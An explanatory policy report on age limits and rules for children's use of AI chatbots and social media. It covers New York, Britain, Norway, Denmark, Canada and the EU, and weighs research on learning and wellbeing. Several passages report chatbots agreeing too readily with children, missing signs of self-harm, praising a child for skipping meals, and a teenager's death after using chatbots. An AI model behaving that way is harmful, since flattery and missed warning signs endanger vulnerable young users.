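Tech:NYC, which represents New York's technology industry, argues that the state's "vague language" could cut teenagers off from tutoring, homework help, coding assistants and career advice. The reported rules don't stop a chatbot from explaining fractions. But a tutor is a kind of authority figure, and a chatbot barred from offering opinions might refuse to say which of two opening paragraphs is better. Cautious companies could also switch off more than the law requires, as websites did after 1998 when they barred under-13s instead of asking for parents' consent.

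*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) makes a broader case against bans. It was written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies. Ambrose accepts that recent deaths show a need for regulation, but thinks legislators are copying policies that already failed for social media. Ambrose argues that checking everyone's age would burden adults and collect more personal data. Instead, parents could set a "child flag" once on a device to tell every app and website that the user is a minor. Ambrose also wants better parental controls and rules for conversations about suicide.

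The flag would solve part of the problem Koh describes, because it would work even when a teenager did not log in. It would not help families like the Habibs unless a parent set it, and a parent who sees no danger may not bother. The parental controls in the CHATBOT Act have the same weakness. A ban doesn't depend on parents' vigilance, but it overrules parents who have thought about it and want their child to use a companion chatbot, such as the mother of an isolated 17-year-old who practises difficult conversations with one.

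Supporters of New York's law reply that it removes only the dangerous features. Common Sense Media called it the strongest law of its kind in the country, and its head, Jim Steyer, described the features it bans as "dangerous, and even deadly". This reply answers the complaint about homework well, but it is weaker for teenagers who find the simulated friendship itself useful, because the law removes that feature. The studies suggesting such a benefit all involved adults, so they can't show whether 15-year-olds would lose much.

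The definition of a companion chatbot may matter more than the age limit. A law that covers only apps sold as companions keeps homework help available, but would not have applied to Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT. A law that covers every chatbot able to talk about feelings would have applied to them, but also to nearly every other chatbot. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology firms are trying to shape state bills so that some of their main products are exempt. It also describes the case of Juliana, a girl from Colorado who started using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

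Zhang Renwen, a communication researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, would avoid part of the dispute by making the safety filters for teenagers the default for everyone. Adults would lose some convenience or have to change a setting, but the filters would still protect a 15-year-old who passed as 20, and they would also protect a 23-year-old in distress.

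## Advice to parents on general chatbots, age by age

Parents who rule out companion chatbots still have to decide when a child may use general chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Common Sense Media, which proposed the limit of 18 for companions, is more permissive about general chatbots. *AI Chatbots and Your Child* (June 2026), its guide for parents, makes a recommendation for each stage of childhood.

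| Age | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| 5 and under | No chatbots |
| 6–12 | Limited use, beside a parent or carer |
| 13 and over | Supervised use for homework and creative work |
| Everyone under 18 | No use for emotional support, mental health advice or friendship |

### Five and under

Common Sense Media advises keeping chatbots away from the youngest children mainly because children that age "can't fully tell AI apart from real people". It adds that small children learn from handling things and from everyday frustrations, such as a hard puzzle or a friend who won't share. Parents might also be tempted to leave reading aloud and storytelling to a chatbot, and lose some of the best moments for bonding with their child.

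The guide cites no study for the claim that small children confuse AI with people. Ying Xu, a Harvard University researcher who studies how children learn with AI, is more optimistic. She says in *Parenting in the AI age*, a UNICEF interview, that even preschoolers can understand simple ideas about what AI is and what it can and can't do. She suggests starting with a robot vacuum cleaner or a smart speaker, and explaining that it follows instructions and responds to voices but doesn't think or feel as people do.

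Both could be right, since a four-year-old may know that the speaker is a machine and still worry that it gets lonely at night. Xu also recommends that parents talk about AI with small children, which is different from letting the children talk to it alone. She suggests that when a child has a question, the parent type it into a chatbot and look at the answer with the child. Common Sense Media would rule out even that before age six.

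Xu also reports that children often learn as much from AI systems designed to teach a specific skill as they do from human instructors. This is evidence against the idea that small children can learn only from people. But a program that asks set questions about a picture book is very different from ChatGPT, which will discuss almost any subject with a five-year-old. And even if a child learns as many words from a program, it doesn't replace time with a parent.

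So the advice for this age is based more on caution than on evidence of harm. Families lose little by following it, because a four-year-old who wants to know why the sky is blue can ask a parent, who can look it up.

### Six to twelve, beside an adult

Common Sense Media's guide warns that chatbots can give primary school children answers that are wrong, unsafe, too difficult or unfair to groups of people, and can agree with the child too readily. It also warns that if answers come too easily, children miss the struggle through which they build cognitive, social and emotional skills.

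A parent who sits beside the child can explain a hard word, question a strange claim or close the chat. Relying on the child to report problems instead would be risky, since most children in Common Sense Media's survey who had seen something unsuitable had not told a trusted adult.

The adult matters even more because ChatGPT's filters for teenagers probably won't protect a younger child. OpenAI doesn't allow under-13s to use ChatGPT, so a parent who follows the guide with a ten-year-old will probably log in to their own account. ChatGPT is then likely to treat the user as an adult and not apply those filters. Google offers Gemini to under-13s under a parent's supervision, but Common Sense Media has rated that version "high risk".

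The guide doesn't define "limited" or give a number of minutes or questions, and its advice is the same for a six-year-old learning to read and a twelve-year-old writing a history essay. It also describes a level of supervision that many families evidently don't provide, given how many children use chatbots before 13.

### What is in the 800 studies

On learning, the guide cites Stanford University research that "reviewed over 800 studies" and says that how a student uses AI matters as much as whether they use it. It recommends tools that give hints and ask questions over those that just give answers.

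The number overstates how much researchers know. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, had collected 818 papers relevant to American schooling from kindergarten to the end of high school. Most described how people use AI or tested the technology itself. Only 20 gave strong evidence of AI's effects, and 14 of those were about students. Seven took place in universities, and the other seven involved high school students in countries such as Turkey, Germany and Brazil. None tested the effect on children of primary school age, the group for which the guide's concern about easy answers is greatest.

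In a November 2026 update, Walker, Fesler and colleagues added 32 strong studies, 28 of which tested tools for students. Five of these took place in American schools. But most of the new studies still used university students, and the school studies the researchers discuss come mainly from middle and high schools.

Walker and colleagues find that using AI to support learning, such as having it explain an idea, is more likely to help than using it to produce work, such as a finished essay. They also find that neither use improves learning consistently.

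One of the studies they describe, which used data from an online maths platform in American schools and universities, shows how producing work can backfire. Some practice problems consisted of text, which a student can paste into a chatbot in seconds, while others relied on graphs, which are harder to enter. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the text problems relative to the graph problems. They also did relatively worse on text problems in supervised tests, where they could not easily use AI. A general decline in maths teaching or motivation should have affected both kinds. The most likely explanation is that students let ChatGPT do some of their practice and learned less from it, although the researchers inferred this from the pattern and did not observe it directly.

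The experiments on tools meant to support learning are harder to summarise. The table describes six of the studies Walker and colleagues discuss.

| Who took part | What researchers compared | Result on a test afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| High school students in Turkey | An ordinary chatbot and an AI tutor that gave hints | The chatbot group did worse |
| 199 American college students | Immediate answers with explanations, and hints first | The group with immediate answers did better |
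| 211 American undergraduates | AI and traditional resources for learning a new topic | The AI group knew more, even a week later |
| 58 American high school students | An interactive AI lesson and a digital textbook | The AI group did better, even 3 to 7 days later |
| 241 German pupils in grades 7 to 9 | ChatGPT with and without prompts about study strategies or the subject's usefulness | No significant difference |
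| American middle school pupils | Maths practice with and without an AI tutor | A gain on practised material only if pupils had to get three answers right in a row |

Common Sense Media's preference for hints fits the Turkish result but not the one from American college students. Walker and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because of the quality of the guidance, which teachers had supplied for the Turkish tutor. Parents therefore can't assume that a chatbot's "study mode" teaches better than an ordinary chatbot that explains its answer well.

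Many parents and teachers also tell children to try a problem before they ask AI, but when researchers required American university students to do this, they found no significant gain in learning. In another experiment, with 42 undergraduates, those who had to answer on their own before using the AI rated it as less credible than did those who could use it freely. The habit may therefore make students more sceptical of AI even if it doesn't teach them more of the subject. It is unknown whether it does the same for a nine-year-old.

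Researchers also haven't tested the long-term fear that a child who gets easy answers for years will become a weaker thinker. In the American studies where learning gains lasted, researchers followed up only three days to a week later. Xu worries most that children who get used to asking AI for answers may find it hard to stop, even if they want to. But she also says that children who misuse AI for schoolwork are often already struggling or have lost interest. For those children, taking the chatbot away would not solve the original problem.

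### From thirteen, for homework and creative work

Common Sense Media relaxes its advice at 13 but still recommends supervision, because teenagers are learning to control impulses and weigh risks and can easily come to rely on AI. It suggests that parents and teenagers ask whether the AI is "helping me learn, or just helping me finish".

At this age, parents supervise mostly by talking with their teenager. The guide suggests asking teenagers to explain the work in their own words, say what they had figured out before asking the AI, and describe where they disagreed with it. Parents can ask these questions without knowing the subject. The questions are also a better check than asking whether the chatbot was helpful, because in several of the experiments that Walker and colleagues review, students enjoyed working with AI more, or found it took less effort, but learned no more than the other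 students.

Starting at 13 is not early, given how many students already use AI. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* cites a 2025 RAND survey in which 54% of American middle and high school students said they used AI for school. In a Danish education ministry survey of pupils in grades 6 and 8, the figure was 44%, according to Jyllands-Posten's *Minister* (2026). Of the Danish users, 70% had AI explain something they did not understand, 68% got ideas from it, and 23% used it to get an answer without solving the task themselves. That last group is about one in ten of all the pupils surveyed, or more if some did not admit it.

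The guide's reasons explain why a 13-year-old needs an adult's attention, but not why the change should come at 13. Impulse control doesn't suddenly improve at that age, and the experiments on learning don't compare 11-year-olds with 14-year-olds. Most makers of general chatbots do set their minimum age at 13. A parent can reasonably treat that as the age at which a child may have an account, and judge separately whether the child is ready.

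### No emotional support before eighteen

Common Sense Media's firmest advice is that no one under 18 should use AI for comfort, mental health advice or friendship. In its tests, chatbots consistently missed signs of depression, anxiety, eating disorders and self-harm unless the tester described them plainly. Some treated warning signs as good qualities, so a girl who writes that she is proud of skipping lunch all week might get praise for her discipline.

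General chatbots did better in the *JAMA Network Open* tests, but those researchers described a crisis openly. Common Sense Media's testers sometimes only hinted at trouble, as many teenagers do.

The guide also points out that a chatbot has no medical training, can't see a person's whole life, and has no qualified expert responsible for what it tells them, but these reasons apply equally to adults. The case for a limit at 18 depends on teenagers being more impulsive and more likely to become dependent, and on the fear that they will put off asking an adult for help.

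Experiments offer little guidance here. Walker and colleagues describe a six-week trial in which an AI wellbeing app improved American college students' resilience and sense of connection but had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. In a two-week trial with 134 university students, AI companions that discussed social dilemmas increased participants' social confidence. Both trials tested purpose-built tools on university students, so neither can show what happens when a 14-year-old confides in ChatGPT.

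The rule is also hard to apply to a child who already confides in a chatbot, as many do. If a parent finds out and responds with a ban, the child may stop or may continue in secret.

### Paediatricians who set no starting age

Someone asked the American Academy of Pediatrics whether to advise families, especially those with children under 15, to avoid chatbots altogether. The Academy replied in June 2026 that this message was probably neither realistic nor the most helpful. Companies have built chatbots into search engines, social media and games, so even a child who never opens ChatGPT is likely to come across one. About two-thirds of American teenagers use chatbots, and roughly three in ten use them every day.

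The Academy recommends that doctors ask about AI as routinely as they ask about sleep or social media. Parents can ask a child to show them how it works, and ask how the child's friends use it and how it makes the child feel. Families can add chatbots to a Family Media Plan, a written set of household rules. The Academy also advises choosing the most protective privacy settings and reminding teenagers that they don't have to tell a chatbot the truth or share everything with it. 76% of teenagers say they are concerned that AI collects personal information without their knowledge.

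Parents should look more closely if a child sleeps badly, withdraws from people, spends time with a chatbot instead of on other interests, or mentions an AI friend. Xu also lists secrecy, and distress when someone asks the child to stop. A child who is being bullied may show most of these signs too, but they are a good reason to start a conversation whatever the cause.

The Academy's advice covers ages 10 to 17, so it doesn't conflict with Common Sense Media's advice about five-year-olds. It also repeats the recommendation that under-18s avoid companion products. The two organizations disagree about emotional uses of chatbots. The Academy lists rehearsing relationships and sharing emotions without being judged among the possible benefits for young adolescents, and it thinks some AI functions may help adolescents who have autism or limited English. However, it cites expert reviewers who found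 that therapy chatbots used by young people were easy to access but poor at therapeutic methods and at assessing risk.

A fixed age is easier to apply, particularly with a young child whose tablet the parent controls. Talking with a child about chatbots is more useful once the child can reach one at school or on a friend's phone, which may be well before 13. But it has not been shown to prevent harm from chatbots, and it is hard for parents who don't use AI themselves. In Scientific American's *How Are AI Chatbots Affecting Teen Development?*, a psychologist who advised the American Psychological Association recommends that parents try the programs before discussing them. She also argues that managing AI can't be left to parents alone, and that companies should design separately for teenagers from the start rather than add safeguards years later.

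### School rules in Norway and Denmark

Governments have said less about chatbots at home than in class. Norway changed its position within two years. Udir's *Alderstilpasset bruk av KI* (2024), guidance from the national education directorate, set no minimum age and left schools to judge what suited their pupils' age and maturity. It also explained that Norway's age of 13 for consenting to online services was irrelevant in class, because a school can't base its use of AI on consent from pupils or parents.

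On 19 June 2026 Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre announced much stricter national recommendations. Pupils in grades 1 to 7 should generally not use generative AI. Lower secondary schools may try it cautiously, and older pupils should learn to use it well to prepare for further study and work. The Decoder gives the ages as 6 to 13 for the youngest group and 14 to 16 for the next, but children in Norway start grade 8 in the calendar year they turn 13, so some begin lower secondary school at 12.

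Norway's education minister, Kari Nessa Nordtun, argued that children should learn to read, write and do arithmetic before they use AI. She thinks the youngest pupils lack the knowledge, critical reflection and self-control to use it well, Elster (2026) reports in *Støre vil ha KI ut av barneskolen*. Common Sense Media's reasoning is similar, but Norway draws a stricter conclusion for primary schools, where an adult is already in the room.

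Støre also pointed to falling results, and one in four Norwegian pupils now reads below the minimum level that the OECD considers necessary for further education and work. But he dates the decline to about 2015, roughly seven years before ChatGPT appeared, so AI can't have started it, and he partly blames smartphones and screens. The studies of AI that produces students' work for them give some support to his claim that uncritical use makes pupils skip steps in their learning, though most of the students studied were much older than the pupils he wants to protect.

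Norway's restrictions on AI in elementary school are less absolute than Reuters' *Norway imposes near ban on AI in elementary school* (2026) makes them sound. Pupils who need AI tools for their education can keep them, according to Digi.no's *Klar beskjed fra regjeringen*. Nordtun also accepts that good AI can help in some situations, such as language teaching. Digi.no's *Kunnskapsministeren ber skoler forby KI-briller* (2026) reports that in August she also asked schools to ban AI glasses, because pupils should not have to wonder whether someone is filming them.

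Denmark moved in the same direction. In November 2025 its education agency published recommendations that encouraged schools to use generative AI to support learning, according to Eurydice's *Denmark* (2025). A year later, new guidelines advised that teaching should normally take place without it, and that pupils should start using it in grade 7 at the earliest, only where it helps them learn the subject. From grade 4, however, pupils should learn what the technology is and how it works. The guidelines are not a ban. Jyllands-Posten reports that 20% of grade 4 teachers already used generative AI with their pupils, and only 29% of school leaders had common rules for their school.

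Danish children usually start grade 7 in the year they turn 13, so the two countries ended up with almost the same age. In both, pupils move into the last stage of compulsory schooling at about that age. This is a convenient time to change a rule because teachers, subjects and expectations change too, but the choice of age isn't evidence that 13-year-olds learn better with a chatbot than 12-year-olds do.

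### An eleven-year-old with a science question

Suppose an 11-year-old called Ingrid has to explain why winter is colder than summer. She makes the common mistake of thinking the Earth is further from the Sun in winter. The cause is the tilt of the Earth's axis, and the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January.

If her father follows Common Sense Media's guide, he sits beside her while they ask a chatbot. The main danger is that she will copy its perfect paragraph. A wrong answer is less of a concern, because a current chatbot will almost certainly correct her mistake. Her father can ask her to explain the answer in her own words, perhaps with a lamp and an orange, and then check it with her in a children's encyclopedia.

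Under the Academy's approach, whether Ingrid may ask alone depends on the family's own plan. Her father might ask at dinner how she used the chatbot and have her show him. He could then find out that she copied the answer or went on to tell the chatbot about a quarrel with a friend, but only afterwards and only if she was willing to show him.

In a Norwegian classroom, Ingrid would normally work from a book and ask her teacher. The recommendations cover schools, so they would not stop her from asking ChatGPT at home, where no teacher could see how she did the work. A Danish teacher would also not let her use a chatbot for the task, but could show the class a chatbot's answer and discuss how the program produced it.

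The closest evidence for a child of Ingrid's age is the American middle school study, in which the AI tutor helped only when pupils had to get three answers in a row right before moving on. The study tested maths, so applying it to science is a guess, but her father could easily copy the idea. He might ask why summer days are longer, what would happen if the Earth's axis were not tilted, and why Australians celebrate Christmas in summer. If Ingrid still believes that distance from the Sun causes the seasons, she will have trouble with the question about Australia.

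## Britain, Canada and the spread of limits for under-16s

On 15 June 2026, four days before Norway announced its limits on AI in schools, Keir Starmer's government in Britain said it would bar social media companies from offering their services to anyone under 16. Starmer's successor as prime minister, Andy Burnham, kept the policy, and the ban is due to start on 26 May 2027.

### What the British rules cover

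*UK under-16s social media rules to reach into gaming and AI chatbots* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Part 3 of the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 already required ministers to restrict under-16s' access to services or features in some form. Ministers therefore did not need a new Act of Parliament, and they laid the first regulations before Parliament on 8 December.

The culture department's announcement, *Childhood first* (DCMS, 2026), sets out a two-part test for the ban. It covers services where users can see one another's posts, if they also have either an infinite feed or a prominent way to interact with other users combined with other persuasive features, such as likes, disappearing stories and recommendation algorithms. The government expects the ban to cover every service on Australia's list of ten except Kick, plus Discord and Pinterest. Ofcom will publish the final list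 in May. Messaging apps, online games and services mainly for education, health or music stay open to children.

Because the test depends on features, a company can escape the ban by removing them, as Self (2026) points out in *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027*. A 12-year-old could still join a forum that shows posts in date order on numbered pages and has no likes or stories. This option gives companies a reason to build services that are safer by design, but an adult stranger might still be able to message the child on such a forum.

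The government plans a second set of regulations, due by May 2027, that would stop under-16s from talking to strangers or livestreaming on any service, unless the company persuades the government that it can manage those features safely. The rules are aimed mainly at games, where children could still play against people they don't know but not chat with them. DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the progress statement that set out the June decision, cites research in which 41% of offenders who had sought contact with a child online first did so through a game.

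Britain has also tried to fix some of the weaknesses in Australia's law, which restricts only accounts. It intends to stop companies from offering infinite feeds to people without an account, though companies can still do so until those further rules take effect. Anna Sabine, a Liberal Democrat spokesperson, called the ban "riddled with loopholes" and warned that children would move to smaller and possibly more harmful platforms.

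The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of a company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A company with £50 billion in qualifying revenue could face a fine of up to £5 billion, far more than Australia's maximum of about A$50 million.

Companies will have to use "highly effective" age checks. Many adults will not have to do anything new because their account is linked to a credit card or is more than 16 years old, according to DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026). But better checks will stop only some kinds of evasion. DSIT's July response to the consultation, also called *Growing up in the online world* (2026), cites a survey in which 13% of 9- to 16-year-olds had entered a false date of birth to get past an age check, and 9% had borrowed someone else's account. A face scan at sign-up would catch many children who enter a false date of birth, but it would do little to stop them from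 borrowing an account. The government decided not to ban VPNs or set a minimum age for them, partly because children also use them to protect their privacy.

At 16, teenagers will gain access in stages. In July the government planned to block their accounts between midnight and 6 am and turn off autoplay and personalised feeds, unless the teenagers changed the settings. The December announcement repeated the curfew and the autoplay rule but did not mention personalised feeds.

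Under the ban, parents have no say in whether a 15-year-old may hold an account. Ministers argue that it will "put the power back into parents' hands". That is true for parents who want to refuse an account and feel they can't, but the ban takes the decision away from parents who would have allowed one.

### What the consultation heard

The government consulted the public from 2 March to 26 May 2026 and received 116,211 responses, including more than 54,000 from parents and 14,000 from children. Parents and children disagreed most about the ban.

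| View | Parents who agreed | Children and young people who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| The benefits of social media outweigh the risks | 11% | 40% |
| All social media should have a minimum age of 16 | 90% (at least 16) | 19% |
| Chatbots should have a minimum age | Over 90% | 66% |
| Chatbots should have restricted features | 95% | 74% |

Ministers have often said that nine in ten parents want a ban. According to the methodology of *Parental support for a social media minimum age of 16* (2026), the figure comes from parents who chose to fill in the full-length public questionnaire, which those with strong opinions are more likely to do. In the Australian regulator's survey, parents' support for the restrictions there was about 20 points lower. British parents may be keener, but part of the difference probably comes from who answered.

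The government also reports that two-thirds of young people wanted to keep under-16s off at least some platforms, which is a much weaker position than supporting the ban it announced. Children generally preferred to restrict particular features. Among young people aged 16 to 21, 53% wanted to restrict infinite scroll for under-16s. Some described what they would lose, and one wrote that social media helps LGBTQ+ children feel safe when they can't come out to anyone in person.

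Academics told the government that evidence on the effects of social media was lacking, and recommended a combination of measures. In a preliminary opinion, the government's expert panel found that the negative effects were small on average across the population. The panel also recognised harms, particularly among young people at high risk, and thought features that encourage excessive use were a credible concern.

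So ministers did not base the age of 16 on the research. They had adopted the principle that "if something looks like it could cause real harm, we will act", and they gave a lot of weight to people who see the worst cases. The National Crime Agency and police chiefs wrote that the internet had become one of the main places where some forms of child sexual abuse occur. Bereaved parents described their children's deaths. The case for acting is much stronger when judged by severe harm to a few children than by average wellbeing. But it is a case for stopping abuse, and it does not show that the age limit should be 16.

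A ban may also miss the children in most danger. The Youth Endowment Fund's *Violence and social media* (2026) surveyed nearly 10,000 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales. Teenagers supported age restrictions, but those closest to violence said they would get around them. The share who had seen violent content on social media fell from 70% in 2025 to 61% in 2026, before any ban.

### A lighter rule for chatbots

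Parents supported a minimum age for chatbots about as strongly as one for social media, but the government set one only for sexual use. It will bar under-18s from chatbots whose main purpose is to provide sexual relationships, and users of general chatbots such as ChatGPT will have to prove they are at least 18 to reach any feature that enables sexually explicit conversation. General chatbots will otherwise have no legal minimum age, so whether ten-year-olds can use them will still depend on the company's terms and their parents.

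DSIT's reason is that children benefit from general chatbots and need to learn to use them. Respondents ranked finding information and supporting learning as the two main benefits. A 15-year-old with dyslexia said that without a chatbot she would struggle and think less of herself.

In July the government added compulsory breaks for all under-18s to reduce the risk that children become attached to a chatbot. It has not yet decided how long or frequent the breaks should be. It is also considering action against chatbots that give harmful mental health advice, and may bar children from some of them.

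These rules do little about chatbots that fall between sexual companions and homework helpers. A companion that avoids sex could apparently remain open to a lonely 12-year-old as long as it imposed breaks, even though 80% of respondents to the full consultation saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship. New York's law would remove the simulated friendship. Britain's approach preserves more useful tools, but it relies mainly on breaks to prevent emotional dependence, and nobody has yet shown that they work.

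### A month without apps in 309 families

While the consultation was open, the government also tested restrictions in homes. DSIT's *Social media restriction pilots* (2026) describes the research company Savanta's study of 309 families with teenagers aged 13 to 17. Each teenager tried one of three restrictions for a month or joined a comparison group with none. Researchers interviewed the teenagers and their parents before and after.

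| Restriction | What families reported |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes a day for each app | Hardest to keep to, because it interrupted conversations |
| No social media from 9 pm to 7 am | Easiest to keep to, with the most consistent improvement in sleep |
| All social media apps removed | Most improvement in focus and family time, but also the most social and emotional difficulty |

eMarketer's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs* compares the restrictions. Families in all three groups thought sleep, mood, concentration and study time had improved. Some teenagers felt isolated or feared missing out, and some tried to evade or renegotiate the limits. Families with a curfew usually got used to it within two weeks.

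These are impressions from interviews. The families knew which restriction they had, and parents who had argued about a phone for a month may have wanted to believe it was worth it. The pilots are better evidence of which rules families can tolerate. The government used them to justify the curfew for 16- and 17-year-olds, but that curfew is optional and lasts six hours instead of the pilot's ten, so it might improve sleep less.

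The isolation in the third group is also hard to apply to a national ban, because those teenagers lost their apps while their friends kept them.

### The Bradford trial

A much larger experiment, the IRL ("in real life") Trial, is designed to deal with that problem. Its leaders are Amy Orben, who also led the British study of sensitive ages, and Dan Lewer of Born in Bradford, a research programme that follows families in the city. ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), the trial's public register entry, gives a target of 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15 in 10 to 12 secondary schools.

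Every participant installs an app on their phone. For half the school year groups, the app limits total social media use to one hour a day and blocks it from 9 pm to 7 am, while for the other half it only records use. After six weeks, the researchers will use a standard questionnaire to compare the groups' anxiety. They will also look at depression, wellbeing, sleep, bullying and time with friends and family, and interview about 30 of the restricted pupils.

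The limits cover eight services, including TikTok, Snapchat, Instagram and YouTube, but not WhatsApp, because families rely on it. They should make a large difference to most pupils, because Born in Bradford's earlier research suggests that teenagers as young as 13 spend an average of three hours a day on social media, according to the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*. In the same article, Orben says she knows of no high-quality study that has substantially reduced social media use among healthy under-18s and examined the consequences.

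The researchers randomise whole year groups because friends affect one another. Suppose that spending less time on social media lowers a girl's anxiety by 2 points on some scale, but being left out of her friends' conversations raises it by 1.5. If she alone gets the limit, her anxiety improves by only half a point, which a trial might not detect. If her whole year group gets the limit, few of her friends are online without her, and the improvement should be closer to 2 points, which is the group effect that Haidt describes.

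If the trial finds no effect even when a whole year group cuts down together, it will be harder to argue that earlier experiments failed to find one only because participants gave up their apps on their own.

Randomising groups instead of individuals makes a trial less precise. Pupils in the same year share teachers, exams and quarrels, so their answers tend to be similar, and a thousand of them provide less information than a thousand unrelated children. Statisticians account for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of pupils in each group and ρ is the share of the variation in anxiety that lies between groups. With 4,500 pupils in 33 groups, *m* is about 136. The trial is then about as precise as one that randomised 1,900 pupils individually if ρ is 1%, or 900 if ρ is 3%. That should be enough to detect a fairly small average effect, but not a change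 in rare harms such as blackmail.

The design has other limits. Each school contains both restricted and unrestricted year groups, so some pupils will have friends in the other group, which will make the difference between the groups look smaller. Pupils will know whether their app is restricting them, which may affect their answers. Six weeks is also too short to show whether waiting until 16 makes children healthier as adults.

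### Whether to wait for the results

Pupils can join the trial until the end of March 2027, and the researchers aim to finish their analysis by the middle of that summer. The ban on social media for under-16s starts on 26 May, shortly before the result of this first large trial of reducing their use is due. Delaying the ban by a few months would have let the government see the result first.

The argument for waiting is strongest if the ban is meant to improve mental health. Children who use social media well will certainly lose something under a ban, and ministers have little evidence of how large the average benefit will be. Some researchers consider the ban too blunt, because online contact matters most to young people who are disabled or marginalised, or who live in remote places.

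But the Bradford trial cannot settle whether to ban children from social media or what the minimum age should be. If a one-hour limit and a curfew reduce anxiety, that supports those measures rather than a ban. Even if they make no difference, the police will still want to keep strangers away from 13-year-olds. The trial also tests one restriction across ages 12 to 15, so it is not designed to choose between a minimum age of 14 and one of 16. A government that waited for proof about the exact age would wait indefinitely, while children remained exposed to the risks that everyone agrees on.

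A better reason for delay is that a national ban makes it harder to learn anything afterwards, because it covers every under-16 and leaves no similar British children to compare them with. The government could have started in a few areas, or applied the rule first to new accounts. Instead, it has asked researchers to study the ban as it happens. Wellcome, a medical research charity, is spending £9.3 million on ten projects involving more than 300,000 young people, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Under-16 Social Media Ban* (2026).

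One of the projects will survey 3,000 young people every year for three years. Victoria Goodyear of the University of Birmingham, who leads one of the ten projects, thinks that comparing teenagers' lives before and after the ban can establish cause (许, 2026, *英国将投入930万英镑开展大规模社交媒体与心理健康研究*, "Britain to put £9.3 million into large-scale research on social media and mental health"). That is optimistic, because the teenagers will grow older over those years and the government is also tightening rules on phones in schools and paying for new youth clubs. If 14-year-olds are happier in 2029, the youth clubs might be part of the reason. Comparing teenagers just under 16 with those just over it would help, provided the samples are much larger than in the Australian study that tried this.

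### Canada's exemption for safer services

Five days before Britain's announcement, the Canadian government introduced its Digital Safety Act, a bill that would also bar under-16s from social media. Unlike Australia's law, it would let platforms apply for an exemption by proving that they meet strong safety standards, as Stan (2026) explains in *Canada's social media ban also takes aim at AI chatbots*. The aim is to make companies redesign their services instead of only keeping children out.

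The Associated Press' *Britain is banning children from using social media* (2026) reports that a company would have to show a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, that it can remove harmful content, including intimate images shared without consent and material that encourages self-harm, violence or hatred. A service could meet that standard and still keep a 13-year-old scrolling until two in the morning. The bill also covers platform design, so the commission might be able to regulate the feed separately.

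The bill would also regulate chatbots, but it would bar under-16s only from social media, so a Canadian 14-year-old could lose access to Instagram but keep ChatGPT, as in Britain. This distinction fits the evidence reasonably well, because the risk from a chatbot depends more on what it says than on who else is using it. It also avoids the need to define a companion chatbot.

The Canadian and British approaches both reward safer design. Canada would exclude children by default and let a company make a case for admitting them. Britain will publish a test, and a company that drops the listed features will fall outside the ban. The British test is more predictable, but the Canadian approach could respond to dangers that nobody has listed yet, if the commission has enough staff and expertise to judge them.

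### One number, several rules

In April 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted 25 countries with some activity on age limits for social media. The table includes the clearest examples and the latest reported step for each.

| Country | Age | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 16 | No accounts on ten services | In force since December 2025 |
| Brazil | 16 | Younger users must link their account to a guardian | In force since March 2026 |
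| Britain | 16 | No access to services that meet the features test | Regulations laid December 2026, due to start May 2027 |
| Canada | 16 | No accounts unless the service earns an exemption | Bill introduced June 2026 |
| Greece | 15 | No accounts | Announced April 2026, due to start January 2027 |
| Indonesia | 16 | No accounts on services considered high-risk | Announced March 2026 |
| Malaysia | 16 | No new accounts on services with 8 million or more users | Requirement reported June 2026 |

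France, Spain, Denmark, Thailand and South Korea were also considering or preparing restrictions in June, according to the Associated Press.

Countries that set the limit at 16 have very different rules. In Brazil, children under 16 need a guardian's supervision, so a parent can still let a 12-year-old join. Brazil also forbids infinite scroll and autoplay. Indonesia's list includes Roblox, which Britain classes as a game and leaves out of its ban.

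The OECD suggested that Australia's choice had anchored the debate. Anchoring is people's tendency to stay close to the first number they hear, even when it has little to do with the question. If an early law sets the age at 16, other governments may discuss whether 15 or 16 is better and hardly consider 13 or 14.

In June, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wrote that it would "aim to use the same model as Australia" and reproduced the Australian criteria. In the same document, it acknowledged reports that compliance in Australia was low and that many children still had accounts, so it can't have been copying a proven success. The studies of age and wellbeing did not identify 16 as a threshold either.

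Governments could have chosen 16 independently under the same pressures. Parents in many countries are worried, 16 is already a familiar threshold for other freedoms, and campaigners such as Haidt recommend it internationally. These are shared opinions and customs, and they don't show what happens to children who start at 15.

Copying another country's limit can still be sensible. A company that has built an age check for 16 in Australia can reuse much of it in Britain, and later countries can avoid earlier ones' mistakes, as Britain has tried to do with logged-out feeds. But copying is a poor way to find the right age. If every country chooses 16, researchers will have no country with a different limit, such as 14, for comparison. Greece's limit of 15 may be useful for this purpose.

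## The European plan for access in stages

The European Union may provide another comparison, because its executive, the European Commission, wants to open social media to children in stages. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, asked a panel of experts for advice, and the panel published it on 13 July 2026. Two months later the Commission proposed a law, the EU KIDS Act ("Keeping Internet Digital Spaces"). It adopts the panel's idea of stages but would give teenagers full accounts a year earlier than the panel's age bands suggest.

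### The panel's age bands

Maria Melchior, of France's national institute for medical research, and Jörg Fegert, a child psychiatrist at Ulm University, led the panel, which met three times between March and June. The European Commission's *Special panel on child safety online* lists participants with very different views. Sonia Livingstone, who favours gradual access, attended the first meeting, and the heads of two parents' movements, Spain's Adolescencia Libre de Móviles and Belgium's Kids Unplugged, attended later ones. Several teenagers also took part.

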